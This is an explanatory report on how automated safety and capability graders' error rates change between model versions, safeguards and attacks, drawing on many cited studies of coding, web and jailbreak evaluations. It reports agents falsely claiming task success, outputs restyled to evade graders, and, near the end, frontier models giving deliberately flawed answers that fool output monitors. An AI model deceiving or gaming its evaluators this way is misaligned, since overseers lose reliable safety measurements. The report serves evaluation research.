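# When an AI Grader's Error Rate Changes Between Model Versions and Safeguards

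## What grader error is and what it means for it to shift

An AI evaluation involves running a model on a set of inputs and judging whether each output is acceptable. In safety testing, a failure is an output that breaks the standard being tested, such as a reply that explains how to make a nerve agent or a step by a software agent that violates its operator's policy. Multiple-choice tests can be graded with an answer key, but many safety tests are open-ended, with too many possible acceptable and failing outputs to list in advance.

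Experts can judge open-ended outputs, but RAND, an American research organisation, says the cost and slowness of expert grading limit evaluation at scale. Evaluators therefore give most of the work to an automated grader, usually a language model that reads the output alongside a written rubric and returns a verdict. Many papers call it a "judge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists scale and consistency as advantages, since one grader can grade a very large number of outputs and apply the same criteria to every model.

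Graders make mistakes even when they aren't language models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these bugs and put the model in a less restrictive software scaffold, the score rose to 95%. The scaffold may explain some of that rise, but a grader that marks correct answers wrong can distort a score. Language-model graders have further problems, which RAND lists as bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical work.

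The Network accordingly advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises using the same rubric and grader for every model in a comparison, so that any difference in scores comes from the outputs and not the judging. This second piece of advice is sound but incomplete, because a grader's accuracy depends partly on what it is grading. Its error can therefore change when the model changes, even if the grader stays the same.

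### The two-by-two table

To measure a grader's error, an evaluator needs a reference label for each output, which is a second verdict treated as correct. The label may come from a human expert, from running a program's tests, or from checking the final state of a database. Each output then falls into one of four cells, depending on the grader's verdict and the reference label.

Several later sections use the following example. A developer has an old model, a grader, and 1,000 of the old model's outputs, each with a grader verdict and a reference label.

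| | Reference label: failure | Reference label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Grader passes | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Throughout, "positive" means "is a failure". The true failure rate, or prevalence, is the share of outputs that are failures by the reference label, 40 in 1,000, or 4%. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags, 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that the grader passes, 912 out of 960, or 0.95. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity, or 5%. The flag rate is the share of all outputs that the grader flags, or 8.4%.

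An evaluator without reference labels has only the flag rate to go on, and in this case it is more than double the true failure rate. The two are linked by an identity that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and others derive from the rules of probability:

flag rate = sensitivity × true failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true failure rate)

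With the example's numbers, the flag rate is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.036 + 0.048 = 0.084, and more of it comes from false alarms than from actual failures.

Rearranging the identity gives a term called Youden's index, or J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader no better than chance has a J of 0. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, traces the index to Peirce in 1884 and Youden in 1950. In the example J is 0.85, so the identity becomes flag rate = 0.05 + 0.85 × true failure rate. A model that never failed would still have a flag rate of 5%, and each percentage point of true failure adds only 0.85 of a point. The flag rate is therefore too high when the true failure rate is below one third and too low when it is above. An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the identity for the true failure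 rate, which is the Rogan-Gladen correction.

How far to trust a single flag depends on how common failures are, which J does not take into account. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer on 288 responses to questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, where a failure was an unsupported claim about the invented thing. The scorer made 120 correct flags, 18 false alarms, 4 misses and 146 correct passes, which gives a J of 0.86, almost the same as in the running example. Yet 87% of its flags were correct, against 43% in the running example, mainly because failures made up 124 of the 288 responses but are rare in the old model's outputs. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for graders of clinical safety. If 1% of cases contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest grader's warnings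 would point to a real one, compared with 63% if 5% of cases did.

### Three changes behind one number

Suppose the flag rate drops from 8.4% to 6.7% in a later test run on similar tasks. At least three different events could have caused this drop, so it doesn't by itself show that the model has become safer.

The model may really have improved. If a new version fails 20 times in 1,000 instead of 40, and the grader is as accurate as before, the grader catches 18 of the failures and raises 49 false alarms, for 67 flags in total.

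The grader's error on the new outputs may have changed instead. A new version could fail 40 times, as often as the old one, but in ways the grader detects less reliably. If the grader catches 19 of those failures and raises the usual 48 false alarms, the total is again 67. The model is no safer, and the grader now misses 21 failures instead of 4.

Or somebody may have replaced the grader, perhaps because its provider updated the underlying model. If the new grader still catches 36 of the old model's 40 failures but raises 31 false alarms instead of 48, the flag count falls from 84 to 67 even though the model under test has not changed.

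These events can also occur together, and different checks expose them. Re-grading an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with reference labels, can reveal that the grader was replaced. But as Li (2026) points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, it cannot reveal a change in error caused by the new model's outputs, because the anchor outputs stay the same. To tell a real improvement from a loss of sensitivity in the grader, an evaluator generally needs reference labels on the new outputs.

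The flag rate also responds much more to false alarms than to missed failures. When 4% of outputs are failures, one extra point of false alarms raises the flag rate by 0.96 of a point, whereas one point of lost sensitivity lowers it by 0.04. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, a study of medical screening, reports a similar pattern. False-positive rates, and especially the gap between two groups' false-positive rates, caused most of the bias in comparing the groups. This is a problem for safety testing because missed failures are usually the more serious error, and the grader in the example could lose half its sensitivity while the flag rate fell by less than two points.

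### Differential and non-differential error

Grader error is non-differential if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same whichever model or safeguard produced the output, and differential if they are not. The terms come from epidemiology, where they describe whether a study misclassifies people at the same rate in each group it compares, as EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains.

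Non-differential error fairly predictably shrinks the measured gap between two models, multiplying it by J, and doesn't change the gap's direction as long as J is above zero. In the running example, a true fall from 4% to 2% would show up as a fall from 8.4% to 6.7%, so a halving of failures would look like a reduction of about a fifth. Clinical trials have the same problem with yes-or-no outcomes, and *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the resulting bias as being towards finding no treatment effect.

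Differential error can bias a comparison in either direction. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* simulates a trial of iron supplements in which the placebo group gives blood from a vein and the treated group from a capillary. Because the two methods err differently, the apparent treatment effect nearly doubles, from 6.9 to 13.3.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using attack success rates, the share of attempts to elicit a harmful output that a grader counts as successful. Two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. J is 0.60 for both. Equal accuracy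 or equal J therefore does not establish that the error is non-differential, which requires sensitivity and specificity each to match.

One possible reason the grader's sensitivity differs between the two models is that they fail different tasks. The 0.90 in the running example might be an average over two kinds of task, with the grader catching 95% of failures on the first kind and 70% on the second, and four fifths of the old model's failures falling in the first. If only one fifth of another model's failures fell in the first kind, the grader's overall sensitivity on its outputs would be 0.75, even though the grader treats both models identically on any given task.

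Medical researchers call this kind of variation a spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, write that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. A safer model might similarly produce fewer and subtler failures, but this is an analogy that needs checking for each grader.

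The other possibility is that the grader treats the two models' outputs differently even when they come from the same task and have the same reference label. Anthropic gives an example from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Some of METR's tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another case, in which two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance. The graders rarely made this mistake with other models.

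Li separates the two possibilities formally. A grader is conditionally non-differential if, for any given task and reference label, its chance of each verdict is the same whichever model produced the output. It is marginally non-differential if its overall sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. Neither property guarantees the other, because a difference in task mix can change the overall rates, and differences in error rates on individual tasks can cancel out across tasks. If only the task mix has changed, error rates measured task by task on the old model may still apply, but if the grader errs differently on the same task, the old model's labels are not enough to determine its error rates on the new model.

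### Reversed coding and imperfect reference labels

Papers differ in which outcome they call positive. Crayton and Chouldechova and colleagues code the bad outcome as positive, as this report does. Lee and colleagues, Fiedler and Li all code a correct or successful output as positive, so their sensitivity is this report's specificity and vice versa. Their false-positive rate is the share of failures that the grader lets through, which this report calls the missed-failure rate. The grader in the running example has a false-positive rate of 5% under one convention and 10% under the other, but J is the same under both.

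Reference labels contain errors too. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth, which simplifies the mathematics. Crayton's reference labels come from another language model, and Crayton states that they are not ground truth. In a set of web-agent tasks that Li analysed, two experts labelled the same 84 attempts and agreed on 89.3% of them. For coding tasks, where the reference labels came from running tests, Li asked a separate language model to re-examine some of the disputed cases. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 patches that failed the tests but that most graders accepted, and on 86 of 175 that passed but that most graders rejected. That model can also be wrong, so these counts do not measure how often the tests erred, but they suggest that some apparent grader errors are errors in the reference labels.

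When failures are rare, a small amount of reference error can substantially distort a grader's measured sensitivity. Suppose the labellers in the running example wrongly mark 1% of the acceptable outputs as failures and make no other mistakes. That adds about 10 spurious failures to the 40 real ones. If the grader passes spurious failures at the same rate as other acceptable outputs, its measured sensitivity is about 0.74 instead of 0.90.

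## How far grader error has moved between models

Software engineering provides some of the most detailed evidence of how a fixed grader's error varies between models, because a program's tests can supply reference labels for many models at once with little effort. Li used 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from GitHub. All 35 ran on mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold that lets a language model run commands in a code repository, so they differ mainly in the underlying model, its settings and the scaffold's version. Li sampled 250 problems and collected each entry's patch, or proposed code change, for each problem. A patch counts as a failure if it did not pass the repository's tests. By that standard, the weakest agent solved 20.0% of the problems and the strongest 77.6%.

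Li then had language models grade the patches. Each grader saw the repository's name, the problem report and the patch, but not the tests, the agent's earlier steps or the agent's name. Li planned to use four graders, but an outage stopped Claude Opus 5.5 after it had graded 87% of the patches, so the main results cover the other three graders on 8,743 patches.

| Grader | Median missed-failure rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median false-alarm rate |
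|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

It is hard to tell whether a patch works by reading it, and these graders are much weaker than the one in the running example, which misses 10% of failures. The medians imply a J of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. But the spread matters more here than the level. GPT-6 Sol missed 2% of one agent's failures and 69% of another's, so no single sensitivity figure would describe it well on both.

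Some of this spread is chance, since the strongest agent had only 56 failures, and some arises because the agents fail on different problems. To remove the second source, Li shuffled the agents' names among patches for the same problem with the same test result. If a grader treated all agents alike, the shuffling would make no systematic difference. For each of the three graders, the actual differences between agents were larger than in any of 9,999 shuffles. By the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 also treated agents differently on the patches it did grade.

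### The link with capability

Li next asked whether the differences were related to the agents' ability. For each failed patch, Li compared the grader's verdict with how often the same grader passed other agents' failed patches for the same problem, then averaged the results to give each agent a score. A high score means the grader passed that agent's failed patches more often than other agents' failed patches for the same problems. Li ranked the agents by this score and by the share of problems they solved. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.83 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.76 for GPT-5 mini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, an average of 0.82.

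The graders therefore missed more failures by stronger agents. The stronger half of the agents scored 21 to 26 points higher than the weaker half, depending on the grader. In the running example, a shift of that size would make the grader miss about 13 of 40 failures instead of 4, while the flag rate would fall by only about one point.

The graders also passed more of the stronger agents' successful patches, so false alarms fell. But missed failures rose faster than false alarms fell, and J, measured on the same problems, declined with capability (an average correlation of −0.75). The graders were therefore not only more lenient with stronger agents but also worse at telling their good patches from bad ones.

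Two checks make it less likely that the correlation is an artefact. In 200 simulations that shuffled verdicts among patches for the same problem with the same label, the average correlation with capability was close to zero, and none came near the observed 0.82. When Li removed 271 empty patches, all of which had failed the tests and been flagged by the graders, the correlation fell only to 0.78.

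### Web, coding and customer-service agents

Li first noticed the link with capability in a different set of data. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, collected 1,302 attempts by four web-browsing agents at tasks such as shopping online or updating an IT schedule, and a team of six experts labelled each attempt a success or a failure. Their results for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks they drew on, already show uneven error. Converted from success rates to failure rates, they are:

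| Agent | Failure rate according to experts | Flag rate of a GPT-4o grader | Flag rate of the benchmark's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9% | 35.9% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 50.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 47.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.6% | 72.4% | 81.6% |

If a grader made errors at the same rates for every agent, it would rank the agents in the same order as the experts, apart from chance. Both automated methods reversed the experts' order by putting Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. The percentages imply that each of these two agents made 78 attempts, so the GPT-4o grader put Qwen ahead by only two attempts. There is clearer evidence that this grader was more lenient with Qwen, since it passed 15 more of Qwen's attempts than the experts did but only 6 more of GPT-4o's. The rules were too strict, partly because they can require exact wording. Lù and colleagues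 describe a rule that rejected a full-sentence answer naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name. A rule like that would penalise an agent that usually answers in sentences.

Li reanalysed 1,106 of these attempts with 15 evaluators released by Lù and colleagues. Fourteen were language models and one was the benchmarks' own rules. All 15 passed failed attempts by Llama 3.3, the weakest agent, less often than other agents' failed attempts on the same tasks, by 6.7 points on average. All 15 also passed failed attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest agent, more often, by 5.0 points on average. These differences are much smaller than those among the coding agents, and only 5 of the 14 language-model graders had error rates that still differed significantly between agents after correction for multiple testing.

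Four agents are also too few to establish a link with capability statistically. Li therefore recorded the link as a prediction for the coding agents before reading any verdicts on their patches. This makes the later correlation of 0.82 better evidence than if Li had found it by searching the coding data. But the record is in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm that the prediction came first.

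Li later repeated the coding analysis on eight configurations of OpenHands, another scaffold for coding agents, using the same 250 problems, three graders and instructions. Li fixed the design after seeing the original results but before seeing the new verdicts. Missed-failure rates again varied widely, from 23.0% to 81.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 9.4% to 57.6% for GPT-6 Sol. The average correlation between the share of problems solved and same-problem missed failures was 0.94. Only four of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight agents give a correlation that strong in either direction. When any one configuration was dropped, the average correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.96.

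This follow-up shows that the pattern isn't limited to mini-SWE-agent. It provides little evidence about other kinds of task, because it uses the same problems. The eight configurations also differ in model, date and computing budget as well as ability.

Results were more mixed for customer-service agents. Li had four graders assess 1,240 conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that checks whether an agent has left a customer database in the correct final state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o on this check. Three graders passed Claude's failures 17 to 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks, which fits the pattern among the coding agents. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, instead flagged Claude's successful conversations 22.8 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's, which reversed the two agents' ranking on retail tasks.

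### Possible explanations

The coding graders never saw which agent had written a patch, so any difference in how they treated agents on the same problem must come from the patches themselves or from errors in the reference labels.

Perhaps stronger agents fail more convincingly. A weak agent may produce a patch that misses the problem, while a strong one may fix the reported fault but break an edge case that only the tests reveal. Lù and colleagues found similar failures among web agents. One agent, asked to buy a particular cereal, put the right box in the cart but didn't buy it, and the GPT-4o grader wrongly recorded a purchase.

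If near misses like this were the main reason, graders should miss more failures on tasks that other agents can solve, since an agent is more likely to come close on those. Li tested this prediction and got different results on different datasets. Among the web agents, the language-model graders missed 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent solved. But among the coding agents, the missed-failure rate was 38 to 48 points lower on problems that every other agent solved than on problems that no other agent solved, depending on the grader. The difference was still 20 to 24 points after Li adjusted for differences between agents and repositories. The corresponding adjustment roughly halved the effect in the web-agent data and left it clearly above zero for only 4 of the 15 evaluators. The customer-service data showed no detectable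 trend.

So near misses are not a general explanation, at least when measured by the share of other agents that solve a task. That share describes the task and does not show how close a particular output came to succeeding. A coding problem that most agents solve may be one where a bad patch is easy to recognise.

The coding graders missed the most failures on problems that few agents can solve. As an agent improves, its remaining failures will tend to fall on those problems, so the grader's overall sensitivity would fall from the change in task mix alone. Among the web agents, task mix had the opposite effect and partly hid the link with capability.

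Another possibility is that agents talk graders into accepting bad work. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that never managed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had done so, and a grader that repeated the claim and passed the attempt. Li ran a randomised experiment on this idea with 21 coding agents and 100 problems. Each grader assessed each patch under three conditions:

- the patch alone
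- the patch with the agent's own closing message
- the patch with a closing message that the same agent had written about a different problem, as a placebo

Adding the agent's own message changed the missed-failure rate by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three confidence intervals included zero, and the highest upper bound was an increase of about 3.5 points. The placebo made no detectable difference either.

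This is good evidence against a large average effect of closing messages on graders that otherwise see only a patch. It doesn't rule out an effect on graders that read an agent's full reasoning, as they did in the example from Lù and colleagues. Closing messages could not have caused the original differences between coding agents, because the graders in that analysis never saw the messages.

Graders might also favour models from their own developer. On the web tasks, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet grader passed Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, but a Llama grader passed Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Li made 14 such comparisons, of which three were statistically significant. These results are consistent with a modest preference or none.

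The τ-bench reversal has a more specific explanation. The written policy forbids an agent from messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke that rule, but the database check ignores it. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it flagged Claude's successful conversations. Because the grader applied a stricter standard than the reference label, a difference in the two agents' behavior produced a difference in measured error.

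### Whether wrong labels could produce the pattern

A correct patch can fail the tests, since tests sometimes check details that the problem report never mentioned. If the tests wrongly fail strong agents more often than weak ones, some of the grader's apparent misses on strong agents' patches are correct verdicts.

Li had GPT-5.5 re-examine disputed cases, giving it the maintainers' fix and test changes but not the test result or the graders' verdicts. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests in only 4 of 139 cases where the tests and all three graders agreed, but in nearly a quarter of the test failures that most graders had accepted, so it was not simply contradicting the tests at random. More importantly, it disputed strong agents' failures no more often than weak agents' failures (a correlation of −0.003 with the share of problems solved).

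Li then adjusted each agent's error rates for the estimated share of wrong labels, which lowered average missed-failure rates by 2 to 4 points. Across agents, the correlation between overall missed-failure rate and share solved was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three graders before the adjustment and between 0.81 and 0.89 after it. Label errors that GPT-5.5 can detect therefore explain very little of the pattern. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may miss the same errors as the graders. Li prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers to label blind, but neither had supplied any labels yet.

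### What would make the link causal

Li describes the link with capability as an association among public configurations. The stronger agents also tend to differ from the weaker ones in other ways, such as model age and possibly the length or style of their code. Any of these differences could explain why their failures are harder to catch.

One could separate them by varying capability alone, for example by running one model on the same problems with several reasoning budgets. Li's data contain one pair of entries that differ only in reasoning effort, but the share of problems solved rose only from 70.8% to 71.6%, too little to be informative.

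In a second experiment, a researcher could take failed patches from strong and weak agents, rewrite a random half in a common style, rerun the tests to confirm that their behaviour had not changed, and grade all the patches again. If the gap between strong and weak agents closed among the rewritten patches, style was the cause. If it remained, the more likely explanation would be that strong agents make subtler mistakes. As a further check, the researcher could plant the same bug in otherwise correct patches from both groups, so that the mistake was identical.

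The closest thing to such an intervention that Li cites is a 2025 finding by Wen and colleagues that training a model on human feedback can make human evaluators accept more of its wrong outputs. This shows that changing a model can change an evaluator's error, although the evaluators were people and the study changed the training method, not capability.

Evaluators have reason to be cautious about reusing an old error rate even if they don't know why the rate changed, because Li found that correcting one agent's score with another's error rates usually made comparisons worse. The cause matters more for predicting future changes. Evaluators should expect sensitivity to keep falling as models improve if subtler mistakes are the cause, but it could rise or fall with each release if the cause is style.

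### Evidence from other studies, and signs of stability

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, compared automated graders of customer-service agents with a verifiable measure of task completion. The graders measured subjective approval, which was unrelated to task success, so a grader that had passed a check against human opinion could still rank agents in the wrong order. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined SWE-bench, AgentRewardBench and a successor to τ-bench, and found that replacing the reference labels with proxy labels can change which agent ranks first. Huang also found that many close differences in rank are too uncertain to settle, with or without proxy labels.

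Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as graders on three benchmarks that ask which of two answers is better. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by agreement with the labels on one benchmark and twentieth on another. A grader's accuracy clearly depends on the material it grades, but the paper reports agreement only by grader and benchmark, so readers cannot tell whether accuracy also varies with the model that wrote the answers.

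Some results point towards more stable error. On AgentRewardBench, most of the language-model graders showed no detectable differential error, and GPT-4o's attempts fared much like the other agents' attempts. According to Li, Huang found that calibrating weak graders on the same data made their probability estimates more accurate even for an agent left out of the calibration, so some of the error must be common to different agents. In the τ-bench data, Li required three of four graders to agree before an attempt passed, and the combined verdicts showed no detectable differential error. The individual graders' errors ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled. A majority vote among the coding graders did not have this effect, because their errors all ran in the same direction.

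When there are few failures to compare, finding no difference in grader error is weak evidence that the error is equal. Sixty failed tasks from a web agent give only a rough estimate of a grader's sensitivity, so a difference of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

### Safety tests

It is unclear whether the capability pattern carries over to safety testing. A stronger coding agent fails less often because it solves more problems, but a model tested on harmful requests may fail less often because it refuses more, and refusals are usually easy to grade. The false alarms on Claude 2.1 described earlier came from how it responded and had no obvious connection to its ability.

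Safety studies often check their grader on a sample pooled across models. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which tests how language and references to time affect model safety, had two experts label 270 responses to check its grader. It reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% (26 responses) and a false-positive rate of 3.7% (10 responses), but both are percentages of all 270 responses. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the responses were failures, so the grader missed about 13% of failures and wrongly flagged about 13% of acceptable responses.

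The study treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in the sample. This inference holds when most responses are failures, as they were in that sample. With error rates of 13% in both directions, however, the grader would flag more responses than actually failed for any model that fails less than half the time. A pooled table also can't show whether the 13% holds for each model.

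Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, put the same 9,415 Chinese-language queries to four models and had seven automated safety graders assess the answers. Their data could show how far each grader's error moves between models. They report errors by risk category and attack method, both of which make a considerable difference, but not by the model that produced the answer.

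Graders' error rates probably differ between these models because the models refuse at different rates. By a keyword count, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 12% of the queries and Qwen3.5 refused 53%. If graders are less likely to wrongly flag a plain refusal than a careful answer on a dangerous subject, their false-alarm rate should be lower on Qwen3.5. Yang and colleagues have published every answer with the model's name, a reference label and all seven graders' outputs, so anyone could calculate each grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model. The reference labels would limit the result, since language models assigned most of them and experts checked only samples.

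## How safeguards and attacks change what a grader sees

A safeguard configuration is the combination of refusal training, system prompt, filters and monitors that a developer places around a model. Developers can change it without retraining the model, and the change may alter what outputs look like as well as how often they are harmful. Attacks can do the same, since a request disguised to get past a safeguard often produces an unusual reply. In either case, the grader has to judge text unlike the text it was checked on.

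The table lists five kinds of output that safeguards commonly produce. "Measured" means a study compared graders' verdicts with reference labels on that kind of output. "Inferred" means the expectation follows from how the graders work.

| Form of output | Error it tends to cause | Sign in the data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed block message or empty reply | Usually none, but the same error on every blocked output if the grader misreads it | Many flagged outputs are identical or empty | Inferred from published grading rules |
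| Partial answer with caveats | Missed failures if only full answers count, false alarms if any engagement counts | Disagreements with experts cluster near the threshold, and "uncertain" verdicts become more common | Partly measured |
| Truncated answer | False alarms on openings that promise help, missed failures if the grader sets a minimum length | Errors cluster among short outputs | False alarms on short replies observed, the rest inferred |
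| Reply shaped by a new system prompt | Often missed failures, if the style moves away from what the grader expects | Errors cluster in one style while the reference labels stay the same | Effect of style measured, link to system prompts inferred |
| Harmful-sounding but useless answer | False alarms | Flagged answers fail when an expert or a test checks their content | Measured |

### Blocked and empty outputs

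A filter that blocks a reply usually returns a fixed message or nothing. Most language-model graders probably grade these outputs correctly. But because every blocked output is the same, a grader that misgrades one will probably misgrade them all. If a filter blocked 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the running example and the grader graded the block message as a failure, the flag rate could rise by up to ten percentage points.

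Safeguards and attacks are most likely to mislead simple rule-based graders. *PandaGuard* (2025), an evaluation of attacks and defences, includes a rule that counts an attack as successful unless the reply begins with one of 30 phrases such as "I'm sorry". A message such as "Request blocked by policy" matches none of them, so the rule would record a successful attack. The keyword grader in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) avoids this mistake by counting providers' block messages and error messages as refusals.

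Researchers also code empty replies in opposite ways. Yang and colleagues labelled them safe, whereas the refusal screen in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) codes them as non-refusals. The choice matters more when empty replies are common. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's filter returned nothing for 82% to 93% of one kind of disguised request. They counted these replies as refusals and reported an attack success rate of 1% or lower. *PandaGuard*'s rule, applied literally, would give a rate of at least 82% for the same replies.

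### Partial and truncated answers

Grading standards differ on whether a half-helpful answer with warnings counts as a failure. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a successful attack. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, counted partial successes as successes when comparing six graders with human labels. A safeguard that turned full answers into partial ones could therefore seem to stop nearly all attacks under the first standard and almost none under the second.

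Replies that aren't plain refusals are also harder to grade. One of Mu's two datasets excludes refusals, and on it the grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used safety benchmark, was 85.5% accurate. A grader that labeled every attack unsuccessful would have scored 78%. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader missed about a quarter of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged about 12% of the unsuccessful ones.

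Some graders can answer "uncertain", so the evaluator must also choose how to count those verdicts. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, among which an attacker has planted false ones. In one setting, the grader found that 59 of 100 undefended answers endorsed the attacker's claim and was uncertain about another 25. With one of the defences, those numbers fell to 2 and 9. The defended system's attack success rate is therefore 2% if uncertain verdicts are excluded from the successes and 11% if they are included. Most of the uncertain cases might well be partial or ambiguous answers.

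There is less direct evidence on truncated answers. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a GPT-4o grader wrongly flagged replies that only restated the request or were too short to be useful, so the researchers counted a reply as a success only if it was longer than 50 words. An answer that a filter cuts off after a cooperative first sentence could cause the same false alarm. The length rule makes sense for their attack, but it would count a harmful answer that a filter stopped after 40 words as a failed attack, even if the important detail came first.

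### System prompts and style

A system prompt can change both how and how often a model fails. Park and colleagues kept each attack fixed and varied only the system prompt, which gave the model an ordinary personality or job. For one attack on Llama-2-7B, a prompt describing a conscientious personality raised the measured attack success rate from 2% to 58%. For a different attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt describing an agreeable personality lowered the rate from 54% to 2%.

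Grader errors at the rates Park and colleagues measured could not produce changes this large. They compared the GPT-4 grader with expert labels on 100 replies, and their percentages imply 3 false alarms among 62 acceptable replies and 5 misses among 38 harmful ones. However, they checked this only once, not for each system prompt, and the error rates seem to have varied between conditions. For one attack on Llama-3-8B, the grader flagged none of 300 replies across six system prompts, whereas a false-alarm rate of 3 in 62 would have produced about 14 flags. That rate is a rough estimate from only 62 replies, but the grader probably had a lower false-alarm rate on these 300, perhaps because most were plain refusals.

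Park and colleagues also tested a keyword grader, which wrongly flagged 33 of the 62 acceptable replies. Its list of refusal phrases includes "As an" and "I'm an". If a system prompt told a model to act as a tutor, the grader would count a harmful reply that began "As an experienced tutor" as a refusal. Park and colleagues used this grader for follow-up tests on two other sets of harmful requests, where Llama-2-7B's rate was 0% under every system prompt. The grader changed along with the requests, so it is hard to tell why the jump to 58% did not recur.

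Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, isolated the effect of style. They took 50 harmful and 50 acceptable replies with human labels and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. A human annotator then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels and agreed with them at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting barely changed what counted as harmful. But the narrative style changed the error rates of all four graders:

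| Grader | Missed failures, original | Missed failures, as stories | False alarms, original | False alarms, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

One reply in 50 is two percentage points, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the HarmBench classifier's missed failures rose from 6 in 50 to 18 in 50. Three graders became more lenient and one became slightly stricter, so an evaluator can't assume that a change of style affects every grader the same way. The bulleted lists made little difference to any grader, and the news style mainly affected the HarmBench classifier.

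Eiras and colleagues did not test system prompts, but a prompt that makes a model write more like a storyteller could plausibly have a similar effect. The model would then look safer to three of these graders without being safer. Altering outputs to mislead a grader can cause far larger errors, and can even make a grader pass every harmful reply.

### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that appear helpful but get important details wrong, even when the models have other options. These answers fooled every monitor the researchers tested that reads only a model's outputs. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, detected the answers reliably, and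 the researchers validated the probes on datasets with verifiable outcomes.

The behaviour varied unpredictably within model families, and more capable models were better at it. A grader's false-alarm rate could therefore rise from one version to the next without any change to the safeguards, making the newer model look less safe than it is.

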